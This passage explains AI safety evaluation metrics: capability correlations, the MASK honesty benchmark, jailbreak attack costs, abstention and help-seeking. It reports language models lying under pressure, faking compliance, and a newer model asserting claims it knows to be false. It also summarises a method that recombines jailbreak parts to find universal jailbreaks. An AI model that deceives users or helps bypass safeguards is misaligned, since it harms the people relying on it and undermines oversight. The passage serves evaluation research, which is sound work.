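Ren and colleagues also recommend that every new safety evaluation report its capabilities correlation, and that designers look for safety properties with a low correlation. A benchmark that gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 would satisfy both recommendations without measuring safety. With 26 models, the rank correlation between random scores and capability has a standard deviation of 1/√25, or 20 percentage points, so the correlation would fall below the study's 40% threshold about 98% of the time. Attacks could not lower a model's score, but a developer could raise it by submitting ten versions of the model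 and publishing the best result, which would average 91.

Repeating a test would show that a benchmark is unreliable if its scores changed completely from one run to the next. But a benchmark that scored models by the number of letters in their names would give the same scores every time, so only comparing those scores with actual harm would show that they don't track safety.

A strongly negative correlation can be misleading too. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that less knowledge counts as safer. The reversed scores on its biosecurity section correlated at −87.5% with capability. A developer could not use this test to pass off a more capable model as a safer one, but a model that knew nothing about any subject would get an excellent score. A model's score is therefore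 informative only alongside a measure of what else it can do.

### Three ways to control for capability

Effective robustness controls for capability by measuring how far a model's shifted accuracy exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts, so the score can rise when standard accuracy falls. If the trend across ordinary models has a slope of 2, a model that loses 5 points on clear pictures and 4 points in fog gains 6 points of effective robustness despite getting worse at both. The change in shifted accuracy, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, shows the decline in fog. A developer can also influence effective robustness by choosing which ordinary models define the trend.

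Another option is to hold the model fixed and compare it with and without the method, as researchers commonly do in OOD detection. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Once a score that rises with capability becomes popular, they expect strong pressure to raise it by using a better model. They say capabilities work gets labelled as safety work because people assume that anything from a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want their grant applications to appeal to funders. Even with the model fixed, a badly trained baseline can exaggerate a method's gains, as it did for some results in open-set recognition. The comparison also cannot help a customer choose between finished products built on different models.

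Ren and colleagues prefer metrics that control for accuracy by design. Their example is calibration error, which leaves out the part of the Brier score that improves with accuracy, so researchers don't have to hold accuracy fixed themselves. A developer can still game calibration error by making the model state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

### MASK: separating honesty from accuracy

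MASK, a benchmark for honesty, is a more ambitious attempt to control for capability. Earlier tests of truthfulness mostly measured knowledge. TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, had a capabilities correlation of 81.2% in the 2024 study. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers under pressure with its answers without pressure, rather than with the truth.

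Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to mislead someone, for instance in a press statement. It then answers neutral questions about the same fact, three times directly and, for yes-or-no statements, twice indirectly. If its neutral answers agree, the team treats them as its belief. Another language model identifies which version of the statement each response supports, and a program compares them. A model that gives 11% in the neutral setting but tells the public that the rate was below 5% has lied, while one that gives 3% in both settings is honest but wrong.

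The team labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of clear cases.

Across 27 models, accuracy had a correlation of 87.3% with training compute, while the honesty score had a correlation of −59.9%. Larger models knew more but lied more often. However, the honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so it treats evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs as favourably as honest answers. The effect is large for small models:

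| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

The smallest model has the best honesty score because it rarely gives a clear answer that contradicts a consistent belief. When only clear answers are counted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most honest of the three. When the team removed cases without a consistent belief, the negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened. Under a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, removing those cases made the correlation disappear. In a forum post on *The MASK Benchmark*, the team claims only that more capable models do not necessarily become more honest.

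The ten attempts also reveal failures that one attempt misses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples in a single attempt and on 42.1% at least once in ten. If every attempt had carried an independent 26.6% risk of a lie, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of examples, so the lies must be concentrated in certain situations.

### Later results and criticism of MASK

The negative correlation did not last. The forum analysis *Smarter Models Lie Less* compared later MASK scores with three capability benchmarks, using 24 to 28 models for each, and found positive correlations of 15%, 47% and 52%. The lowest could easily be due to chance. Honesty training may work better on more capable models, or the developers of the most capable models may do more of it. More evasive answers could also have raised the scores.

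Some newer models score so close to the top of the MASK scale that the test has little room left to show improvement among them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, gives Claude Mythos Preview a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%. But honesty can get worse from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

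Experiments on a single model are better evidence that researchers can change honesty separately from capability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it wrote, which raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest when the model already knew the relevant facts or was given them in the prompt, and smaller for questions about statistics.

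It is less clear that MASK measures dishonesty in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks only one statement per example, so it misses lies about anything else. A second language model that read the full transcripts often found lies in responses MASK had labelled honest. According to the paper, this is less serious when researchers are only comparing models, since large differences should still show.

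Other measures of deception have not matched MASK well:

- *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often nine models faked compliance with requests. It found no significant relationship with how often they lied on MASK, although nine models are too few to rule one out.
- *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a game in which an imposter must deceive the other players. GPT-5 scored high on MASK but was about average as an imposter. A model can be good at deception in a game and still be honest with its users, so this is weak evidence against MASK.

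Developers now use MASK to judge their own models. xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty for releases, according to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The company then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training that model to be honest and measuring the result with 1,000 MASK questions. Anyone can train a model on the 1,000 public questions, so the MASK team kept the other 500 private to detect overfitting.

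### The cost of a successful attack

A security metric can fix the attacker's goal and measure what it costs to reach. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It tested for specific harms, including help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts, wrote software that recombined them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. It looked for a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find one.

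An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost an estimated $58, and one that worked only for cyber requests cost an estimated $24. Attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in several layers of defence.

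Under a simple model, a failed search can set a lower limit on the expected cost of a successful attack. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c/p. After N failures, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, so the expected cost is above about cN/3. Spending $42,000 without success would therefore support a lower limit of about $14,000. This assumes that future attackers search in the same way. FAR.AI warns that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

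Attack cost is harder to inflate than a score on saved prompts, but developers could still inflate it. They could block the specific attack components in the software, which is a reason to keep some attacks secret, as FAR.AI did. They could make a model refuse every question about chemistry, so the metric also needs to count how many harmless requests the model refuses. They could also reduce an attack's success rate from 80% to 70%, which would remove it from the count even though it would still be dangerous.

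A model that is expensive to attack protects the public only if attackers cannot easily switch to another. If all four models can give equally useful help, the relevant price is the lowest one, $58, and the average is a poor measure of the risk.

### Letting a model abstain

Many systems can decline to answer and pass a case to a person. Selective prediction measures how well they do this by having the model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

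The right threshold for answering depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with an abstention. If a mistake does harm L and an abstention does harm c, answering is better when (1 − p)L < c, where p is the probability that the answer is right. If a mistake is 50 times as harmful as an abstention, the model should answer only when p is above 98%.

A model that never answers makes no mistakes, so an error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers. Average coverage can also be misleading, because a medical model could reach 90% by answering every case from one hospital and hardly any from a smaller one.

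More capable models have an advantage on this measure. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a test of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. At every level of capability, the probability that chat models assigned to their chosen answer was a poor estimate of its chance of being right. But it helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more capable models. A more capable model can therefore have lower selective error both because it makes fewer mistakes and because it better ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right.

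Researchers can partly separate these effects by comparing a model with random and perfect abstention. Suppose two models each decline the 20% of questions on which they are least confident:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error on all questions | 20% | 10% |
| Error on the 80% it answers | 10% | 6% |
| Error if it abstained at random | 20% | 10% |
| Error if it abstained perfectly | 0% | 0% |
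| Share of avoidable error removed | 50% | 40% |

Model Q is safer to use, but model P is better at choosing when to abstain. A developer could raise the last figure by adding mistakes that the model easily recognises, so the error rates need to appear beside it.

Agents can abstain by stopping partway through a task. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools and scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Adding instructions on when to quit raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning only that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the experiment did not compare these prompts with a general reminder to be safe, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

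### Asking for help

Plaut's work also tests whether detectors designed for unfamiliar images help an agent that has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and by the end it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided enemies, jumped over gaps and ran past the coin to the right-hand wall.

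The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, then compared its average reward with how often it asked for help. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability, much like Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 detector. In the other, called Heuristic, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. More sophisticated OOD detectors did no better than asking for help in randomly chosen levels.

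The heuristic works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer, which gives it more chances to ask for help. If the chance of asking at each step (q) is 1%, the chance that it has asked is 39% after 50 steps and over 99% after 500. Plaut acknowledges that the heuristic would be useless if reaching the wall killed the agent. Even the best methods had only moderate success. Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those in most out-of-distribution tests. A high AUROC on unfamiliar photographs is therefore poor evidence that an agent will ask for help when it needs to.

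In theory, asking for help can protect an agent even from irreversible mistakes. In Plaut's example, one action brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever, so an agent that learns by trying both may get stuck with the wrong one. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, but in an unfamiliar situation it asks a mentor to demonstrate what to do. They prove that over T steps, both the number of requests and the regret (the gap between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's) grow more slowly than T. If requests grew as √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

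The bound on regret also limits the probability of catastrophe. If an early mistake had probability p and lowered reward by one unit at every later step, it would add about pT to the regret over T steps. Regret can therefore grow more slowly than T only if p shrinks towards zero as T increases. This makes permanent disaster unlikely over a long period, though not impossible.

The proof assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns to similar situations and can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut calls perfect measurement unrealistic, and the CoinRun detectors failed at a much easier version of it. Liaw and Plaut later proved a result that doesn't require a mentor. Their agent can fall back on a safe action that earns nothing, and it tries its usual behaviour only in situations close enough to familiar ones. Their proof assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar,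 and that situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which would not hold if an attacker chose them.

### A worked audit

Suppose researchers invent a training method for a network that reads road signs in cars. The harm they want to prevent is a crash caused by reading a speed limit as at least 20 km/h too high. An auditor tests the method on the original network and on a larger one. Among ordinary networks, accuracy in bad weather equals twice the accuracy on clear pictures minus 110 points. All the numbers are invented:

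| Measure | Original | Original with method | Larger | Larger with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear pictures | 90% | 89% | 92% | 91% |
| Accuracy in bad weather | 70% | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| Points above the trend | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Error in bad weather at 80% coverage | 20% | 16% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Share of avoidable error removed | 57% | 48% | 57% | 47% |
| Signs misread with saved stickers | 90% | 10% | 60% | 8% |
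| Cost of finding a new sticker that works on three quarters of signs | $40 | $45 | $42 | $46 |
| Dangerous misreadings in 10,000 ordinary pictures | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The method improves accuracy in bad weather by 5 points on the original network. The other 2 points above the trend come from lower accuracy on clear pictures. The bad-weather gain shrinks to 2 points on the larger network, so it may disappear as networks improve.

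The method also makes the networks worse at choosing when to abstain. The original network with the method is more accurate than the larger network without it when both answer on every bad-weather picture, but it makes slightly more errors when both answer on only 80% of them.

The fall from 90% to 10% on saved stickers is the most impressive result and the most misleading, because an attacker who searches again finds a new sticker for $5 more. The cost of repeated searches on the same network varies by more than $5.

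The count of dangerous misreadings is too small to show whether the method prevents crashes. If the true rates were 3 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 400,000 pictures per network for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers can claim differential progress on average accuracy in bad weather, but not on security or on the harm they named. If the cars can run only the original network, the company has a reason to use the method while it collects more evidence on dangerous errors. If the cars can run the larger network, the method reduces errors by only half a point once the system can abstain.
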